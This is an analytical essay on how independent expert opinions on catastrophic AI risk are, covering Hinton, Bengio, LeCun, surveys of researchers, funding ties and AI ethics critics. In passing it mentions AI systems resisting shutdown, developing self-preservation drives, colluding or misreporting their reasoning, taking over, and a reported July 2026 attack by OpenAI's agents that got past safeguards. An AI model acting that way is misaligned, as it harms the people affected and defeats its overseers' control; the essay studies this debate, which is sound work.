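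Their change of mind in 2023 adds very little evidence on whether humans could control AI. ChatGPT was good evidence of what AI could do but hardly any evidence that it would try to take over. Hinton's opinion on this point was much the same in 2015. Bengio had assessed Russell's argument as a reviewer and found it sound. His assessment is worth something, especially given his technical knowledge, but he was checking the same argument as everyone else who read Russell's book.

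Bengio's worry about misuse, however, did not come from Russell and others, since he had complained in 2017 that they were neglecting what people might do with AI. He later told Obsolete that the danger doesn't depend on "all the complicated arguments" about alignment, because some people would deliberately build machines that are independent of us and want to preserve themselves.

Surveys of other AI researchers help test whether a changed judgement about capability is enough to make someone more worried. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance moved 13 years closer, as Obsolete notes. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at about 5%. Both results can hold because the main question about bad outcomes had no time limit, and a danger can come sooner without becoming more likely. The surveys show that many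 researchers were surprised in the same direction as Hinton and Bengio without becoming more pessimistic.

### A change of mind against their own interests

People usually trust a statement more when the speaker would rather not make it. Bengio writes that it is painful to suspect that your life's work may be destructive, and that this tempts researchers to accept reassuring arguments. He includes himself, admitting that before 2023 he had been "somehow looking the other way". If he is right, famous AI researchers were mostly under pressure to be complacent, and Hinton's and Bengio's warnings deserve more trust because they accepted the evidence despite that pressure.

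The weight of their warnings as evidence can be overstated. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave Google. Warning that your invention might end humanity also implies that it is extremely important, so the warning isn't purely an admission against interest. And we hear about Hinton and Bengio because they changed their minds, while senior researchers who tried ChatGPT, found it impressive and kept their earlier views drew little coverage.

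### LeCun, who had the same training

LeCun is the obvious comparison. He worked with Hinton in Toronto as a young researcher and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s. All three defended neural networks when they were unfashionable, and LeCun signed the same open letter in 2015. He saw the same systems in 2023 and drew the opposite conclusion. He told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours and any cat can jump to the top of a shelf, but that no AI came close to such things apart from over-engineered self-driving cars. He expected physical intuition to be the big challenge of the next decade.

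LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is largely about capability, the question on which their judgement was most independent. A reader who trusts Hinton and Bengio because of their first-hand knowledge of neural networks must give LeCun the same credit. All three could be right about what they noticed, since a system may write very well and still be unable to load a dishwasher.

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is good evidence that training in this school doesn't determine what someone thinks about catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence that training has no influence, because three people are a very small sample and all three believe that artificial networks can eventually do whatever brains do. Someone who rejects that belief might say that they share a single mistake and disagree only about when its consequences will arrive.

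Employment fits the pattern a little better. In 2023 LeCun was running AI research at Meta, Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was at a university. But LeCun has since left Meta without becoming worried, and Hinton still worked at Google when he changed his mind.

### Hofstadter and some earlier surprises

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is a more independent voice on capability than either of them. He had spent his career on a different theory of thinking, based on analogy and self-reference, and had good reason to expect neural networks to fail. In an essay for The Economist in June 2022, he mocked GPT-3 for supplying a date when he and a colleague asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. A year later, he said in a podcast interview that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard,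 that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity.

Hofstadter's report that neural networks work is valuable evidence because he had hoped they would fail. Any bias he had about them was the opposite of Hinton's, so their errors are unlikely to be strongly correlated. But he too had met the older ideas. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil among the speakers. He also had no particular argument about control. He was most upset by the thought that machines would make human minds look trivial, which could happen without any catastrophe in the sense used here.

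Hofstadter's former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell disagrees with him about the risk, much as LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against the claim that AI is an existential threat, and Bengio argued for it.

Some senior scientists had been surprised by AI progress years earlier without being convinced that it was a reason for alarm. According to The New Yorker, Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in 2014 that no machine would be able to describe what was in a picture for at least twenty years. Google announced a system that did it a month later. Poggio dismissed its captions as automatic associations without understanding, though he conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon revised his view of AI's capability further.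 He no longer felt, as he had 25 years before, that there were gaping holes in what researchers knew about building AI, but he reported this as progress rather than a reason for alarm.

These cases suggest that a jump in AI capability mainly alarms people who already believe that a very capable AI would be hard to control. Hinton believed this in 2015, and Bengio had learned the argument by 2019, so both had encountered the inherited argument before the new evidence arrived.

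### Ties since 2023

Hinton and Bengio are now much less independent of each other and of the field than when they became worried in 2023. They were the two leading signatories of the extinction statement of May 2023, which Krueger first suggested. In October they were the first two names on a position paper that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its many co-authors included people who had never built an AI system, such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

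In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals. Its core model would only make honest predictions about the world, and developers could use it to check and restrain more capable systems. Its first backers included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, among the same few sources that fund much of the field. By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic because he thought this approach might work (Fortune, 2026). His optimism could reflect good results or a founder's natural hopes for his project. The project also depends on the inherited argument that goals make AI dangerous, since otherwise removing them would not make it safer.

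None of this affects the value of what the two men concluded in spring 2023. If two people see a car crash and give separate statements that evening, those statements remain separate even if the witnesses later become business partners. But anything they say about the crash after that is harder to count as two opinions. The same is true of the paper on a possible intelligence explosion that Hinton and Bengio put their names to in September 2026. Readers who find its argument convincing should be more worried, but they shouldn't add its authors' names to the two opinions they already counted in 2023.

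## Do unworried machine learning researchers share a source too?

Unworried practitioners have no shared source comparable to the Singularity Institute, but they don't hold thousands of independent opinions either. Most of them learned the same methods from similar courses, and many work for companies that profit from AI. If shared sources reduce the weight of agreement among worried researchers, they must also reduce it among unworried ones. The effect is harder to judge than it was for a book or a funder, because practitioners mainly share experience of building AI systems, which is also the best reason to listen to them.

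### The same few departments

A small minority of universities train most American professors. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, studied 295,089 professors who worked at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. Of those with American doctorates, 80% had earned them at 20.4% of universities. The training of computer science professors is also concentrated. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, used records of 5,032 computer science professors in the United States and Canada, half of whom had trained at 18 of the 205 departments that award doctorates in the subject.

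This still leaves a lot of variety. If training were spread evenly among the 18 departments, and evenly among the other 187, two professors picked at random would have about a 1.5% chance of having trained in the same department. The true chance is higher because some departments train far more people than others, but it is probably far below the 54% chance that two random dollars of AI safety funding came from the same funder.

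Morgan and colleagues also tested whether professors carry ideas between universities when they change jobs. For five research topics, they checked whether the first person to publish on the topic in each department was a new arrival who had already worked on it. They then shuffled paper titles among the researchers to see how often this would happen by chance. New arrivals brought four of the topics, including quantum computing, to more departments than chance would explain. The exception was deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, which new arrivals brought to 35% of the departments that took it up, compared with 34% expected by chance.

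The missing effect could be an accident of the data. But perhaps professors took up deep learning because of results anyone could read about, rather than through colleagues from particular universities. If opinions about AI risk also spread through papers, conferences and social media, a list of who trained where will miss most of the influence.

Shared training also does little to explain why practitioners disagree with worried researchers, since many in both groups went to the same universities. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun belonged to the same school of research and still disagree. Anyone who learned from Russell and Norvig's textbook also encountered the worry more than most people do. Shared training could more easily lead both sides to make the same mistake, for example about how fast AI will improve.

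### What building AI teaches people to doubt

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophy approach. Engineers start with problems that existing systems have, including small ones that seem likely to grow. Philosophers start by imagining very advanced systems, and will use thought experiments that resemble nothing anyone has built. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses this distinction to interpret a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

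Some of his respondents wrote down their objections to a short text on AI risk. They didn't describe how they came to their opinions, so their answers don't prove that their work formed them, but the engineering habits in the objections are easy to recognise.

One source is suspicion of grand forecasts. A respondent compared a projection of AI progress to Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending trends in computing power until machines match the brain. Another wrote that if trends could predict the future, "I would be a very rich man investing in the stock market". This suspicion comes from real experience, since AI has a long history of broken promises. But a researcher who dismisses every grand promise about AI provides no evidence about any particular one, even if they are usually right. If one in twenty such promises comes true, they will be right 95% of the time, but each dismissal has a likelihood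 ratio of 1, because they would have dismissed the promise whether or not it was going to come true.

Suspicion has also misled researchers recently, as it misled Tomaso Poggio about machines that describe pictures. Between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the typical date researchers gave for human-level AI moved 13 years closer. If the later answers are more accurate, many of the earlier ones were probably wrong in the same direction. This is about the closest anyone has come to observing a shared error among AI researchers, though it concerns timing rather than danger, and some of the researchers who made it were worried about AI.

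Another habit is to demand measurements. One of Field's respondents complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". This standard protects machine learning from clever but unfounded arguments. But nobody can safely run the experiment that would show whether people can control a superhuman machine. We therefore learn little from the doubts of a researcher who would accept only that experiment, and more from those of one who would have accepted partial evidence, such as tests of whether existing models resist shutdown.

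Practitioners don't seem to simply trust benchmarks (the standard tests for scoring AI systems) over arguments. For the 2022 survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to work with human language, for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Respondents greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in the usefulness of benchmarks. Some prominent sceptics distrust benchmarks too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns in a presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluations of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

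Machine learning researchers also share the daily experience of watching AI fail. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their one greatest worry about AI, 4% named its performance, and one of them wrote that it can "very confidently convey wrong information". This experience teaches them things that a polished demonstration doesn't show, but they may be generalising from systems that will soon be obsolete. An engineer who formed an opinion of language models while debugging one in 2022 has good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about its successors.

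The same failure can support either side. One engineer may see the program that drove its boat in circles to collect points as an ordinary bug, while another sees it as an early case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If this applies to AI, hands-on experience should make practitioners doubt both confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance.

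### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, and how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

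He found two clusters of opinion. In the first, AI is seen as a controllable tool. People who thought that future AI will have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the second, AI is seen as an uncontrollable agent, and the belief that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves goes with the belief that researchers should be concerned.

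These beliefs cluster, but the respondents don't divide neatly into two camps. On most of the disputed statements, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Still, someone who holds one of these beliefs is more likely to hold the others, so a sceptic who gives three of them as reasons shouldn't get credit for three separate assessments. The same goes for a worried researcher's reasons. The beliefs also seem to be correlated with what respondents want. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People who think AI is easy to control have good reason to want it sooner, but wanting it could also have led them to think it is easy to control.

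The most quoted result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in Field's detailed results). This is weaker evidence of widespread worry than it sounds, because 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, just as a civil engineer can believe both that bridge designers should be concerned about earthquakes and that newspapers exaggerate them.

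### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of the sample knew the argument about power-seeking, called instrumental convergence, fairly or very well, while 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

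A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who think AI might kill everyone have more reason to read about how than people who think it's nonsense. Or contact with the AI safety community could lead people both to worry and to learn the vocabulary. Field worked on the survey as a fellow of ERA, a Cambridge programme for AI safety research that also paid for it, and he found most of his safety researchers among its fellows, who would know the vocabulary and be worried whichever came first.

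Field's percentages and averages only fit if the breakdown by profession includes about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers. Those safety researchers may have affected one of his most striking comparisons, which concerns scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people). Among respondents who knew the idea well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The safety researchers' average answer to that statement was so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all of them were in the well-informed group, which had around 25 members, removing them would raise the share who agreed from 15% to about 20%. A gap would remain, but it would depend on the answers of about four people.

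Knowing a term is also a poor test of whether someone has considered the idea. Although 63% of respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51% thought that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. At least 14% therefore accepted a version of the claim while barely knowing its usual name. Some of them may have got the idea from films. Others may have worked it out themselves, which would make them more independent than a graduate of an AI safety course who gives the same answer.

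If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. The experiment was small, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment. Vael Gates's hour-long interviews seem to have had more effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that reading one good article would make sceptics worried.

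Field's perspective influenced the survey in other ways. He compares doubt about AI risk to the doubt about climate science that delayed climate policy, and he took his classification of sceptics' objections from Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. But he built the nine statements from objections that researchers had raised in Gates's interviews, and he acknowledges that people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. He also reports, though it doesn't flatter his own side, that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did.

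### Does the answer depend on the field or the country?

If scepticism were part of a local research culture, we would expect it to vary between specialities and countries. The NLP survey covers only one speciality. In the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT brought language models to wide public attention, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure can't be compared directly with Field's percentages, because "plausibly" could cover a very small probability and a nuclear war might not cause extinction. To find differences between specialities, someone would have to ask vision, robotics and language researchers the same question at the same time.

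O'Donovan and colleagues compared countries only by checking whether researchers in the United Kingdom differed from the rest on any major issue. They found no substantial differences. This may reflect a single international culture in the profession rather than similar views reached independently in many countries, because AI researchers around the world read the same papers and the survey reached only people who could answer it in English. The AI Impacts surveys did find a difference between researchers educated in Asia and in North America, but it concerned timelines, not danger.

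Beliefs about AGI divide researchers more clearly than nationality does. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods could produce it.

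If many unworried practitioners share an error, it is most likely this belief about current methods. The belief is valuable expert evidence if they hold it because they have studied the methods' limits, but thousands of them could be wrong together if they hold it because everyone around them does. AI has become much more capable since they answered, which is some evidence against the belief, although they could reply that newer systems do more than scale up the old approach.

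### What industry money can do

In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020, almost 70% did. Neil Thompson, who studied this shift with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out" of AI research. The money behind these jobs could make practitioners' agreement weaker evidence, in the same ways that grants could for agreement among worried researchers.

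A salary could make a researcher more likely to call AI safe whatever the evidence, just as the grant in the earlier example could make her more likely to call it dangerous.

The surveys contain only weak signs of this. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers in firms were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much. Almost none of them named AI's environmental effects as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. Yet they were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and lost jobs (9% against 7%), and neither worry reflects well on an employer that sells AI. Field's industry respondents were slightly more likely than his academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but less likely to think that safety work wastes time. He had only about 14 industry respondents, so neither difference means much.

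It isn't obvious which opinion an AI company would want its researchers to hold. Reassurance helps keep regulators away, but telling investors that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, so researchers at these companies could please their employer by being worried.

Companies also choose whom to hire. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* analyzes publication records and finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry. This suggests that companies select for talent, and they have no obvious need to ask candidates for their views on extinction. But candidates also choose where to work. A student who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to turn the job down or join a safety team. Either choice would leave the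 ordinary engineering teams with a larger share of unworried people than the graduating class had. Someone could measure this effect by asking doctoral students about AI risk before they look for jobs and tracking where they end up.

Industry's effect on what gets studied is easier to see. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies, alone or with universities, have produced most of the best-performing models since then. Professors who can't afford to build such a model have to rely on whatever access its developer allows, which makes both frightening and comforting claims harder to check. Most of the practitioners O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought the technology industry has too much influence on research priorities.

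Industry money has one advantage over philanthropic money for AI safety because it comes from several rivals. No company has anything like Coefficient Giving's 70% share of its field, and someone who falls out with Google can apply to Meta. But if strict regulation would cost every company money, moving to a rival doesn't remove the pressure to think that regulation is unnecessary.

### Sceptics who disagree with each other

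Sceptics can reply that they don't share a source, since they give different reasons for not worrying. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was about timing. LeCun's is mainly that current methods lack abilities that any cat has. One of Field's respondents thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, while another thought the real danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

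Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They separate the invention of a method from its effect on the world. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model, and companies then turn it into products, such as a tool for writing code. Some people start to use the products, and organisations later change how they work to take advantage of them. Each stage takes time, so a sudden jump in what models can do needn't cause a sudden jump in their power over people.

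They also reject the idea that control depends entirely on giving AI the right goals. A published summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists other methods they discuss, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of failure instead of trying to stop AI from spreading. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

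Several independent reasons would make the sceptics' conclusion stronger. Suppose any one of three reasons would be enough to show that catastrophe is remote, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is then 87.5%. If all three depend on a single assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, that chance is at most 50%. Ng's point about timing and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption might both depend on the assumption that AI won't speed up its own development or adoption, though they seem separate because AGI could arrive tomorrow and still take decades to spread. Worried researchers who expect an intelligence explosion reject that assumption.

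Sceptics may also have reached their conclusion first and found reasons for it later. Worried researchers are suspected of this when they stop believing in Bostrom's scenario but remain worried, and the same suspicion should apply to sceptics. A sceptic might have said in 2015 that AGI was too far away, in 2022 that language models were a dead end and in 2026 that adoption will be slow. They may have learned something each time, or they may have been looking for a new reason to believe what they already believed. Surveying the same sceptics every few years about their main reason could help to distinguish the two.

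Ng's position also matters because a great many practitioners first learned machine learning from his online course, which makes him the nearest thing they have to a common teacher. But the course taught methods, which students can learn without sharing his view of AI risk, so it is a weaker shared source than an AI safety syllabus that argues for a view of the risk.

### "Normal technology" becomes a shared source

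Since 2025, many sceptics have shared a source, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question of the debate. A critical post from the same year on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, says the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the post's author admits to sharing that wish. Wishful thinking could lead many people to the same error. But readers can want a conclusion to be true and still have good reasons for accepting it. The claim that people worry about AI because someone pays them has the same weakness.

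In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that interest in their essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. They call this strange, and ask how reliable people's evidence can be if one product changes their view of where AI is going. Everyone who became a sceptic that week was reacting to the same event, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. The same applies to people who became worried because of ChatGPT, unless, like Bengio, they could explain which specific expectation it had overturned.

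The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder test of the essay's argument. Audits, monitoring and limited access are supposed to prevent such attacks, but whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place didn't. A defender could answer that the company then brought in outside investigators, as an airline does after a crash, and that people learn to control a normal technology this way. One failure doesn't show that the methods can't work, but this answer depends on failures staying small enough to learn from, which worried researchers doubt.

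O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results in the essay's terms, concluding that most AI researchers see AI as a normal technology. Their respondents can't have taken that view from the essay, because they answered the survey in the summer of 2024, about nine months before it appeared. A researcher who stopped worrying after reading the essay in 2026, however, got the argument from someone else, even if they checked it carefully. The same is true of one who started worrying after reading *Superintelligence* in 2014.

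## Do AI ethics scholars who reject catastrophic risk share a source?

AI ethics and critical scholars share many texts, a few academic traditions and some funders, but nobody has surveyed them about what shaped their views on catastrophic AI risk. They also agree less than outsiders tend to assume. Someone who "rejects" the risk may think that a catastrophe is impossible, improbable, or less urgent than the harm AI already does, or that talk of it serves AI companies. Only the first two are claims about how likely a catastrophe is.

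### Which critics make which claim

Hardly any well-known critic says that a catastrophe is impossible. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, one of the fiercest opponents of the researchers who worry about catastrophic risk, as writing that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* complains that belief in AGI makes a program that predicts words look capable of much more. But even if AGI is a myth, someone could still use a less capable program to design a pathogen.

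The philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail that an AI takeover is improbable. The literature review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) summarises his argument against an intelligence explosion. He argues that hardware is improving more slowly than it did, that research is becoming less productive, and that a machine improving itself would run into physical limits. Thorstad used to work at the Global Priorities Institute, which has close ties to effective altruism, so his doubts probably have a different source from those of most AI ethics scholars.

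The claim about urgency is much more common. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote an article whose title called for a focus on real harm "over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, recalls how she first encountered the worry in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Someone told her that even a minute chance of extinction mattered more than anything else, because so many people could live in the future. She found this ridiculous. She objects to a way of setting priorities, and we can't infer from that what probability she would give extinction.

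Gebru and Torres also argue that people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as a term that companies like OpenAI made "central to their marketing efforts". Both claims can be true however dangerous AI is, just as a firm that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglary whether burglaries are common or rare.

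Some critics make none of the four claims. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that pursuing AGI keeps researchers from asking which goals are worthwhile and who gets to choose them. A researcher who worries about catastrophic risk could agree with this whole objection.

### The texts, people and funders they share

Many of these scholars use methods from science and technology studies, which teaches them to ask who is making a prediction and who gains from it. When asked about a risk to "humanity", they also ask which people would suffer first and who is already suffering. Wang traces this habit to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and other feminist scholars. When philosophers write about a subject S who knows some proposition, for example, feminist critics ask who S is.

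Scholars in a second tradition document discrimination by algorithms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Virginia Eubanks wrote about what automated decisions do to poor people who depend on public services.

The best-known shared text is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published in 2021. They warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from huge, unchecked collections of text, and produce fluent sentences without understanding them. Google forced Gebru out during a dispute over the paper, although it said she had resigned. The paper isn't about extinction, but a reader could easily conclude from it that a "parrot" could never do anything very dangerous.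 If many readers did, they may share an error that the paper doesn't contain.

The same few names recur among the critics, as they do among worried researchers. Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the AI Impacts survey for leaving out ethics conferences, co-wrote the parrots paper under a pseudonym. She also wrote the paper against AGI as a goal with fifteen others. Three of those fifteen had already written *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI that Bareis and colleagues call the only work comparable to their own review. Because of these shared authors, the three papers shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

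After leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society. Hanna directs research there. Ford and MacArthur have also supported AI Now. These foundations have long funded work on inequality and civil rights, so they have reason to choose scholars who study discrimination, just as Coefficient Giving has reason to choose people worried about extinction. Many AI ethics scholars depend on neither kind of funder, because universities and governments pay them. Germany's research ministry, for example, funded the review by Bareis and colleagues.

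### The survey that doesn't exist

For researchers worried about catastrophic risk, we have Open Philanthropy's survey of influences, a poll about whose forecasts people rely on, and Ahmed and colleagues' study of the safety community. Nothing similar seems to exist for the critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) say in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that equivalent scholarship on the AI ethics community "is lacking". They leave open how far funders encourage the two sides to attack each other.

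This lack of evidence doesn't show that the critics formed their views independently. Worried researchers look more dependent on one another partly because they often ask one another where their opinions came from. If someone asked 200 AI ethics scholars to name the four things that most influenced them, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a few supervisors and a few conferences might well be named as often as Bostrom and 80,000 Hours were. Or the answers might vary more, since the critics come from law, sociology, philosophy and computer science.

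Students' existing views probably also affect which field they enter. A student who thinks AI might kill everyone is unlikely to choose a doctorate on fairness in hiring software, and one who finds that idea silly is unlikely to apply for a safety fellowship. Researchers could test this by asking doctoral students in both fields about catastrophic risk when they start and again when they finish.

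### Who writes with whom

Until then, the best measurements are of who works together. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their network study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), started with 102,329 conference papers. They searched these using handmade lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author by combining their papers' scores. Only 9.5% of the papers matched keywords from both lists.

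Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, so about 17% crossed between safety and ethics. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half would have crossed. The true separation is probably smaller than this suggests. The percentages for safety, for ethics and for both together seem to fit only if each person was counted in a single field. But about half the people studied had worked in both, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one field.

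Roytburg and Miller also examined how few people connect the fields. They paired safety authors with ethics authors, traced the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. They write in the abstract that 5% of papers account for most of the connections, but their detailed results are about authors. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels in one test and randomly rewired the collaborations in another.

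| Chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Collaborations rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The figures in the first column, which make the link between the fields look extremely fragile, are almost as high when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific authors connect everyone in this network, including people within the same field, so their importance is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. The study's better evidence of separation is that chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels had been random.

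Co-authorship shows who has had a chance to influence whom, but not what anybody believes. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun wrote an article on deep learning together in 2015 but now disagree about whether AI could end humanity. Two people who have never met can get the same opinion from the same book. A researcher who has published only on fairness may privately put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% without having to say so in her papers.

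### What they write about

If the two fields rarely work together, agreement between them should count for more than agreement within either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such agreement in 3,550 papers, which they sorted by origin instead of by keyword. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and most of the 1,780 safety papers came from laboratories and researchers known for safety work. One of them read every title and abstract and recorded which risks and remedies each paper discussed.

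Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers discussed the unequal effects of climate change, the use of algorithms to manage workers, and people's inability to contest automated decisions. Safety papers discussed AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in their research, which safety researchers almost never did.

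Researchers in both fields worry that nobody understands how large models reach their answers, that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, and that governments don't coordinate their rules. If each field concluded from its own work that benchmarks are unreliable, that is good evidence that they are. But the two may not have reached this conclusion independently, since both read ordinary machine learning papers, where the same complaint is common. None of these shared worries amounts to agreement about extinction. We can't tell from the study whether an ethics researcher who writes about opaque models fears that the models will take over or that a bank will use them to refuse loans.

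Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of abstracts in the two fields has become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The fields may be learning from each other, but the researchers point out that AI writing tools could be making everybody's prose more similar.

### A critical reading of the worried literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, belong to a tradition of research on how societies talk about future technology. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk. They narrowed the 233 entries they found to 81 papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

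They found that many authors define AI by comparing it with humans, assign exact probabilities to events that nobody knows how to model, and move from discussing existing AI to discussing AGI without defining AGI. Almost none discussed the chips, money, ownership or politics that any advanced AI would depend on. This last criticism is strong, because an argument for explosive growth needs to address the supply of chips.

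But the 81 papers are a poor sample of the case for worrying. The search terms selected authors who use the terms "existential risk" or "uncontrollable" AI, mostly philosophers and computer scientists speculating about the far future. One paper proposes building humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs", and another applies a Catholic theologian's ideas to evil machines. Much of the technical work on AI safety appears as preprints outside these databases, and the reviewers acknowledge that critics, too, seem to publish elsewhere. So their sample can't show how many scholars accept the risk or how good the best arguments for it are.

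Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They call the predicted catastrophes "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have compared with the actual miseries of the present. Yet they say earlier in the paper that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. The gaps they found in 81 papers show that those papers don't establish the danger, but not that the danger is small.

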